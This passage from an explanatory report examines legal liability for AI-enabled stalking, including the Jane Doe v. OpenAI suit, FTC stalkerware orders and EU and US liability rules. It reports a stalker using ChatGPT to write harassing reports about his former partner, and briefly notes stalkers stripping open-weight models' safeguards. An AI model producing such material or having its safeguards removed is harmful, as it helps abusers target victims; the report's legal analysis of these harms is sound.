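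The FTC was tougher on SpyFone in 2021, when it banned the company and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business and ordered them to delete the data and notify people whose phones the app had monitored. Notification was probably the most valuable part of the order for victims, since many would not have known about the app. In December 2025 the FTC refused Zuckerman's request to lift the ban.

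The FTC's approach suits stalkerware because the maker can prevent the harm most easily, and the product has little value if it can't be used secretly. But two cases are few compared with the thousands of samples that Jadhav and colleagues analysed, and neither order compensated the victims.

### Are AI developers liable for their users' acts?

The lawsuit most relevant to stalking is *Jane Doe v. OpenAI*, which a woman filed in San Francisco in April 2026. Edelson PC's complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write dozens of pseudo-psychological reports about her and sent them to people she knew. In August 2025 OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. An employee reviewed the account the next day, decided the deactivation was a mistake, and restored the account.

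Doe reported him to OpenAI in November. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing, and he went on to threaten her life. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with Doe's account of the November report.

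One of her claims against OpenAI is negligent entrustment, the rule that makes someone liable for lending a car to a driver they know is drunk. The claim depends on what OpenAI knew, so the company's own detection system may be the best evidence against it. This could discourage developers from looking for abuse. de Mello Barreto points out that US law lets AI companies tell the authorities about an immediate danger to life but doesn't clearly require them to. A duty to act on credible reports from victims would be easier to meet than a duty to find every stalker, and it would apply equally to developers who don't look for abuse.

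Doe also has to show that ChatGPT caused the harm, even though her stalker sent the reports and made the threats. Causation might be easier to prove if a chatbot had given a stalker an address, since the stalker could go there the same day.

On 13 April a judge kept the man's account suspended until a hearing in May and ordered OpenAI to give his chat logs to Doe's lawyers. The emergency order didn't decide whether OpenAI was liable, and other cases haven't answered that question either. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide proceed, but the company and Google settled in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). By September people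 had filed more than 30 such suits against AI companies, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

Legislators could decide the question of developers' liability first. In March the White House proposed stopping states from holding developers liable when other people use their models to break the law. Tran, who analysed the proposal, expects narrow design rules to remain valid under such a law, but thinks a broad duty to monitor users would be easier to challenge. By that reasoning, a state could still require chatbots to withhold private home addresses, but might not be able to make developers search for stalkers among their users.

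Minnesota has passed a narrow rule of this kind. The state can fine companies whose AI tools let users make fake nude images of real people, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). In September a judge refused to suspend the law while xAI challenges it, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. He hasn't yet ruled on whether the law is constitutional, according to Gizmodo. A similar law for people-finding tools would need more exceptions, because detectives and reporters have good reasons to find people.

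The EU's new product-liability directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims can claim for medically recognised psychological harm, and a maker's liability isn't reduced when someone else's act contributed to the harm. But victims still have to show that the product was defective, and no court has decided whether a chatbot that helps a stalker counts as defective.

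### Cases the law doesn't reach

The AI Act tries to reach foreign tool makers by also placing duties on importers and distributors. A face-search website that sells directly to the public doesn't need an importer or distributor. Regulators can instead put pressure on its payment companies or web hosts, if those are within their jurisdiction.

The developer of an open-weight model may be easy to find but have little legal responsibility. The AI Act applies its bans and high-risk rules to open-source systems but exempts them from most other duties. The product-liability directive excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A victim in the United States could argue that releasing the model was negligent, but the developer would reply that the stalker had removed the model's safeguards.

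Governments are largely exempt from these laws or immune from suit. The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, and Illinois's biometric law exempts contractors working for state and local agencies. In 2017 a US appeals court dismissed a suit by an American in Maryland who said that Ethiopia had put spyware on his computer. The court held that Ethiopia was immune because part of the alleged wrongful act took place abroad.

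That immunity doesn't always extend to suppliers. Another appeals court ruled in 2021 that NSO Group, as a private company, couldn't claim it, which allowed WhatsApp's lawsuit to continue. For an exile, the company that sold the tool may be the only party worth suing, even if the government was more to blame.

All these claims require the victim to know which tool the watcher used. Doe knew about ChatGPT because her stalker sent her its reports, but she still had no access to his chat logs when she sued. The new EU directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, but a victim has to know which company to name.

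In 1980, California's highest court heard claims from women injured by a drug their mothers had taken decades earlier. The women couldn't tell which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. A stalking victim who can't tell which tool was used against her would find it hard to use that rule. The pills were all alike, but chatbots, face-search sites and data brokers work differently from one another, and most of them will have had nothing to do with how the stalker found her.
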